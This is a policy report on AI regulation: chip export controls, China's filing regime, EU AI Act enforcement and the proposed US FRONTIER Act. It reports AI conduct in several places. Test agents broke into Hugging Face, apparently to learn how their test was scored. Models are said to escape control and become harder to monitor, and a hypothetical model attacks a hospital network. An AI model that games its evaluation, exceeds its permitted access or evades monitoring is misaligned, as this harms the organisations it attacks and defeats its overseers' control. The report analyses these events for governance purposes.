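Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. One of Huawei's large AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from published research, train on the answers of American models and rent chips abroad, which do not count towards China's 10%. The seven-month average covers only the best models, and a country with less compute may still struggle to run its models for many customers or test as many new ideas.

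Neither figure isolates the effect of export controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might have bought fewer chips even in an open market. But Chinese companies' interest in the H200 and the prices they pay smugglers suggest they want more chips than they can get. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much.

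Export controls on AI chips may not have slowed AI development as a whole. While demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it cannot sell to Chinese ones, so the controls change who trains the next model more than how much training takes place.

### Whether the controls help Huawei

Hawkins reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become his company's main Chinese rival. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. Some American officials accepted a version of this argument in December 2025. They thought selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would reduce China's incentive to become self-sufficient.

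Epoch AI's research suggests that Huawei mainly lacks manufacturing capacity, rather than customers as this argument assumes. American controls also cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have often had many defects and that its limited supply is split among several developers, which makes large training runs harder.

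The Chinese government also wants self-sufficiency whether or not Washington permits sales. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and it considered requiring H200 buyers to buy Chinese chips too. American sales are therefore an unreliable way to keep China dependent. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade than over two or three years, because a protected market could eventually help Huawei and its suppliers develop the equipment they lack.

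### Tracking chips and the pending bills

Location verification would address smuggling by checking where chips are after the sale. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 km, so it could be in a data centre across the border in Malaysia. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. The chip also has to sign the reply with a secret key, or another computer near Singapore could answer for it.

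The method cannot locate a chip that a smuggler has disconnected, though the missing reply may prompt an inspection. It also cannot identify who is renting a chip that has stayed in place. Even so, officials could learn of a missing shipment within days, and the parties to a treaty could use similar checks to keep an international register of chips.

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). This weakens the technical objection, though software that a customer runs may be easier to tamper with than a check built into the chip.

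The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

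Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law. But by 4 December Congress had not published the final text or voted on it, and the White House could still seek changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for chips.

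If the OVERWATCH Act passes, the president will no longer be able to offer Blackwell chips to China in trade talks while the ban lasts. BIS can now change its licensing policy without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H20 and H200.

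## Conditions on market access: China's filing system and the EU AI Act

Export controls on chips restrict what foreign developers can buy. A government whose people are valuable customers can also restrict what developers sell to them. Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess many public AI services and file them with the state before launch. The European Union (EU) lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval, but can investigate a model afterwards and remove it from the market.

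### What China tests before launch

China's national internet regulator and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Their stated aims include promoting the technology's "healthy development" and safeguarding national security (Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*).

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The measures set no compute threshold, so a laboratory can train a model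 of any size without filing, as long as it does not offer the model to the public.

The assessment mainly covers the content a service generates. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

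The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The second limit stops a provider from passing by refusing to discuss Chinese history or politics at all.

Some of the requirements concern training data. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The provider must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025. The tests were not designed to find out whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

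A company cannot lawfully open a covered service until it has completed the procedure officially called "filing". Filing therefore works much like a licence, though the word suggests that the provider only has to notify the regulator. A lighter procedure, registration with a local office, applies to products that run on a model someone else has already filed. For example, a travel company that added a chatbot based on a filed Alibaba model would only need to register it.

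China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An application must display its model's name and the filing or registration number, so app stores and users can check whether it is legal.

If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it, order changes or suspend the service. The regulator can also ask network operators to block a foreign service that does so. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese App Store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. In 2025, the regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign whose targets included unfiled services.

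### Whether filing has slowed Chinese developers

The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the government cleared a first group of services. Part of the delay arose because the government did not finish the rules until July. Baidu kept improving the model while it waited.

Filing has since become routine. Providers completed it for 133 services in September and October 2026, or about 66 a month, twice the average since the system began. The total had been 988 at the end of June (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year (Zhang, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*, 2026). Filing has not kept AI from the Chinese public, but these figures cannot show how many services would have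 launched without it, or how much sooner.

Substantial development also appears to happen outside the filing system. 魏 (2026), in *陸AI大模型突破1500個居全球第一 用戶逾6億人...普及率42.8％*, cites an official figure of more than 1,500 Chinese large models by early 2026, well over the number of services filed even months later. Models that companies use internally probably account for some of the difference, though counts of models and services are not directly comparable.

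China's rules clearly affect public products. The chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, declines to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Yet DeepSeek's R1 model, whose weights it published in January 2025, performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI had then released. Filtering data and preparing for tests take engineers' time, which may have held back smaller companies in particular. The best Chinese developers have trailed American models by seven months on average, more likely because of a shortage of chips than because of the rules.

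### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

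If a model is above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and hacking. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Chinese tests mostly cover a service's answers, whereas the EU requires providers to assess what a model could do by itself or enable someone to do.

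Most leading providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that does not sign must show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

The provider assesses the risks itself and does not need the Commission's approval before release. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties therefore depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

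### From information requests to withdrawal

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin with a request for information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

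The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which is close to what Anthropic paid to settle Bartz.

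For such a company, losing the European market could easily cost more than the fine. But a withdrawal order would still let it train the model and sell it elsewhere, and could not recall weights already published.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it had any power to compel answers. On 31 July, its officials said both companies had told them privately about their models' attacks on other organisations before disclosing the attacks publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

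The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

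In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

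By early December, the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of any model under the Act, nor had it restricted or withdrawn any model or fined any provider. This is not surprising, as its powers had begun only four months earlier, but its speed in an emergency is still untested. The American government, by contrast, got Fable 5 taken offline within hours.

The AI Office is still preparing to test models at this level. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for evaluations. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, worries that the office may lack the staff and political support to act quickly, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An unnamed European official acknowledged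 that the EU's heavy dependence on American technology makes it harder to confront American companies.

The head of EU technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act does not automatically ban such a system. The Commission would have to show that the risk was serious before ordering a withdrawal, and the company could challenge the order in court.

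### Whether the AI Act reaches a model in testing

The attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations happened during tests, which the Act exempts if they take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power to investigate them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

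An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act does not apply to testing but can be enforced if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Act can be enforced over the July attack. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

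The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the attacks happened on real companies' computers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits a planned experiment better than an escape.

The Commission has a better argument if the developer later releases the model in Europe. Since it counts pre-training as part of a model's life, it could argue that the provider should have been managing systemic risks from the start. That argument would not apply to a model the developer never released. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament concluded that the Act does not cover research or testing and called for closing the gap. The Commission disputes their reading, but a clear amendment would be safer than relying on a court to accept the Commission's interpretation.

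### Delayed releases in Europe

AI companies have often released products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 and brought it to the EU about eleven weeks later. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large technology platforms, and most European iPhone users got them the following spring.

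Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it published the weights that September, it did not license the multimodal versions to companies or individuals based in the EU. Text-only versions remained available to them.

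Critics of European regulation treat these cases as evidence that it deprives people of useful technology and puts European businesses at a disadvantage. Supporters reply that a company may delay a product to pressure legislators, or because it has not yet done what the law reasonably requires. Both explanations could apply to the same delay, and companies seldom publish the internal documents that would show which mattered more.

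Supporters of the AI Act can also point out that it directly caused few, if any, of these delays. Google's and Meta's problems were mainly with privacy law, and Apple blamed competition law. All four decisions came before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, although companies may already have been preparing for them.

Boursorama reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad. A model's absence from Europe is therefore weak evidence of the effect of European law unless the reason for it is known.

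Privacy law has also stopped a service. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI kept its models running elsewhere during the block. Meta had likewise already trained the multimodal models it withheld from the EU, so its decision changed who could use them but did not prevent their development.

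### A model trained abroad and never sold there

Suppose an American company trains the model from the earlier example (9 × 10^25 FLOP) in Texas and offers it only to American customers. The Chinese rules do not apply, because the service is not offered to the public in mainland China. The Chinese regulator could block the company's website, but the company would lose no customers because it serves none in China.

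The AI Act would not apply either, despite the model's size. A provider outside the EU has duties only if it places a model on the EU market. Publishing the weights where Europeans can download them would normally count as doing so, but under the Commission's guidelines a developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model itself.

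If the American company wants European customers, the Act affects what it does in Texas. It must have a copyright policy that meets EU standards wherever it trains the model, assess the model's risks and protect the weights. It will probably apply many of these measures to the version it sells at home, because running two security programmes for one model makes little sense. China's limits on training data could also affect how a foreign developer works, but it might find it easier to train a separate version for China or stay out of that market.

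The Act's influence therefore depends on how much a company wants to sell in Europe and which model it wants to sell there. A developer could offer Europeans an older model and keep its strongest one for its own research. The Commission could inspect the older model and fine the company over it, but the Commission reads the Act as allowing action over the stronger model only if that model escaped and did damage in the EU.

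## Statutory duties with an emergency stop: the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

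Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said an incident like that week's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a press release from Trahan's office. Work on the bill had started before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they later split it into separate bills and put the safety rules for the largest models in the FRONTIER Act.

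Most of the bill requires developers to publish, report and hire outside inspectors, which they can do while they carry on working. Section 8, however, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a model in an emergency.

### Who the bill covers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. The threshold is 10^26 operations, so it covers the model in the earlier example, whose total reached 1.1 × 10^26 with reinforcement learning. The developer's duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

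| Tier | Revenue and spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
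| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research but earned less than $50 million would stay in the lowest tier and need no framework, auditor or IVO. The Secretary could still halt its work in an emergency.

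In the framework, a developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements, but developers would set their own risk thresholds. An auditor checks each year whether the developer has followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

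Large developers would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration differs from a licence because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete registration. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include the theft of weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

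The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as loss of control. If OpenAI first had good reason to suspect its agents on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public about the attack. The deadline limits how long a company can keep an incident from the government, but it doesn't help the company notice one. Each breach of these publication and reporting duties could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

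### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping from control.

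A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover harm that builds up over many small incidents, such as a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each.

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's methods. The test also allows a developer to impose a large risk on the public if the expected benefits are large enough, even if most of those benefits go to people other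 than those at risk.

### Whether the inspectors can stay independent

The idea of licensing private inspectors for AI is older than the bill. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them. These regulators could pay experts more than a government agency can and change their methods without a new regulation.

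Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

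An IVO cannot order a developer to do anything. The bill would fine a developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but not for rejecting its recommendations. A developer with a bad report could therefore keep operating until the danger became imminent enough for an emergency order. The public would see a redacted version of the report, which might put some pressure on the developer.

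The developer would also choose its IVO and presumably pay it. This arrangement has created conflicts of interest in accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, a year before Enron's accounting fraud came to light. The conflict could be worse for IVOs because very few companies would be in the top tier. An IVO with two clients would lose about half its income if it offended one of them and was replaced.

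The bill has some safeguards. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market was independent.

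The bill forbids the annual auditor from having financial ties to the developer or receiving payment that depends on the result. It does not repeat these rules for IVOs, although their judgement matters more. Instead, the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Those rules could also have the government assign IVOs to developers, which would remove the IVOs' reason to please a client.

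IVOs would also be almost immune from lawsuits. Someone harmed by a model could sue its IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept work that might expose them to billions of dollars in damages. But the immunity would cover careless work too, so keeping IVOs honest would depend mainly on the threat of losing their licences.

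### How an emergency order works

The Secretary of Commerce can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.

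The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can stop training, release or internal use, or restrict only certain users or purposes. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through distillation.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order, but may choose the official who presides.

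The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant testing methods, it must also apply them and include the results. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent.

A court cannot normally review a provisional order until there is a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

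Suppose the developer of the 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP model spends $1.5 billion a year and earns more than $50 million, which makes it a large developer without an IVO. On 1 March it learns that the model, which its engineers use internally, has escaped their control and attacked a hospital network. It reports the incident on 4 March. The Secretary decides that a second attack could kill more than 50 people and that same day serves a provisional order suspending all use and further training of the model.

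Congress must receive a copy by 7 March. If the developer waits until 14 March to request a hearing, the Secretary has until 13 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 18 April, so the Secretary issues a final order on 15 April, which lasts until 14 July. By 15 April, the developer has lost 42 days before any judge could ordinarily consider whether the order was justified.

This is a weakness in the bill. A developer could go to court earlier only with a constitutional claim, for instance that the procedure itself is unlawful. If courts treated the release of a model as speech, the developer could cite *Freedman*, which requires prompt access to a court. Anthropic's draft bill would avoid this problem by making the government persuade a judge first, but that might take too long if a model were already attacking hospitals.

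The procedure would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, when the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5. The Secretary would have had to identify a catastrophic risk and disclose the evidence at a hearing. But the resulting shutdown lasted only 18 days, so even under this bill it could have ended before a court heard the case.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export law for other reasons, such as keeping technology from foreign intelligence agencies, and an administration might present its concerns in those terms.

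An order could stop an American company from training a model, which neither the June controls nor a release licence could do. A foreign developer might lose its American customers, but the Secretary could not easily stop its data centres abroad. An order also could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

### State laws, SB 1047 and the kill switch

Much of the bill resembles state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute threshold and makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared, according to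 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure and fines, and neither gives an official an emergency power like the one in Section 8.

California's SB 1047 was stricter about releases than the FRONTIER Act, which allows a release unless the Secretary intervenes. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also selects models by size.

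The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote in the new Congress, would bring back the shutdown requirement. Crowell & Moring report that it would make companies maintain the technical means to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act allows an order before any harm has occurred, but does not expressly require a working off switch. The two bills could complement each other, because a legal power to halt a model is of little use if its developer cannot find and stop all its running copies.

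The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues as the FRONTIER Act. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that fires a critical auditor or ignores its board committee breaks no law.

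### Whether the bill would act too late

Supporters of the bill include the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and the Canary Institute for AI Policy, according to a second press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Daniel Parshall, the Canary Institute's director, said that going from draft to bill in seven weeks was astoundingly fast for Congress and that the revision had closed gaps and tightened deadlines.

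One argument for the bill is that officials know little about what happens inside frontier developers. Incident reports and inspections would give them evidence on which to base stronger rules later, and Section 8 would let them act in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, is more guarded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

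The most serious criticism is that a developer can release a model on the day it publishes its report, without anyone's approval, while the Secretary can halt the model only when a catastrophe is already imminent. That might be too late to stop an escaped model that is copying itself from one computer to another. The bill also handles gradual dangers poorly. A company might hand more and more of its AI research to its models over a year without any single step looking like an emergency.

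The inspections would also start slowly. If the bill became law in July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the main regulations, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish frameworks. If the first IVO received its licence when the regulations appeared, very large developers could wait until late 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. Until then, the Secretary would have the emergency power but not the information the inspections are meant to provide.

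### The dispute over state laws

Section 9 would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already in force. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws on matters such as fraud.

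This preemption covers developers of any size, although the bill's duties start at 10^26 operations. A state could not make the developer of a small biological model publish its assessment of catastrophic risks, and the federal government would not require it either.

The June draft had a broader ban on state laws about how developers build models, but the ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill introduced in July has no expiry date. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling (Roll Call, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists Public Citizen and the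 trade union federation AFL-CIO as critics. Two large technology trade groups supported the draft.

The industry mainly objects to having to follow different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

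*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an argument by CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. The concern is reasonable for state AI laws in general, but it is a weak argument for Section 9. Few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations, and Schruers's example was conflicting rules on age verification, which the bill would leave to the states.

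Utah's HB 286 shows what is at stake for the states. It would have applied above the same compute threshold and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots, publish plans to protect children. It would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a state senate primary against an incumbent in June and plans to reintroduce it.

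Attempts to displace state AI laws without a federal statute have had little success. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treated some as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission can erase state law. Congress can override state laws, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

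On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. This would answer Carson's objection, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. If Utah enacted a new bill with the same terms as HB 286, its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its whistleblower rights would go beyond those in the July bill. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The full text was not public by the end of November, so it is unclear which method Trahan intends.

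### The state of the bill in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but there was no public sign of either by early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

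Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would address part of the complaint about gradual dangers.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House, enough to pass a bill without Republican votes, and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. If Trahan lost Obernolte's support, she could lose other votes too, because he leads the House Republicans' policy committee and would be well placed to persuade others.

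## A statutory ban: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

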